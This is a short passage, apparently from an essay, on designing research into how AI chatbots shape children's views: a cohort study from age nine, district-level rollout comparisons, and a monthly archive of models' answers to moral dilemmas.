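A good study would question children at about nine, before most have started using AI, and follow them to adulthood. Comparing heavy users with light users is not enough, because they probably differed before they used AI. The study could also use accidental differences in timing, as Cantoni and colleagues did with China's textbooks. If one district gives its pupils an AI tutor two years before a similar district nearby, researchers can compare neighbouring cohorts in both. They should compare whole schools or districts, since a child who never uses AI may still be influenced by it through classmates.

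Researchers would also need a record of the advice. Models change every few months, and a provider may withdraw an old one before anybody has tested it. An independent group could put the same few hundred dilemmas to each major system every month, using accounts set up for teenagers, and keep the answers. If the survey found that one provider's users had become more alike in their views, researchers could check whether those views had moved towards the answers its model gave at the time.

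Part of the baseline can no longer be collected. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and researchers can't go back and ask the 17-year-olds of 2021 the questions that earlier surveys left out. Monitoring the Future and similar surveys can supply the rest of the baseline. In the United States, 64% of nine-year-olds had not used a chatbot or AI companion in the autumn of 2026, so a study that began in 2027 could still question many children before they start using one.
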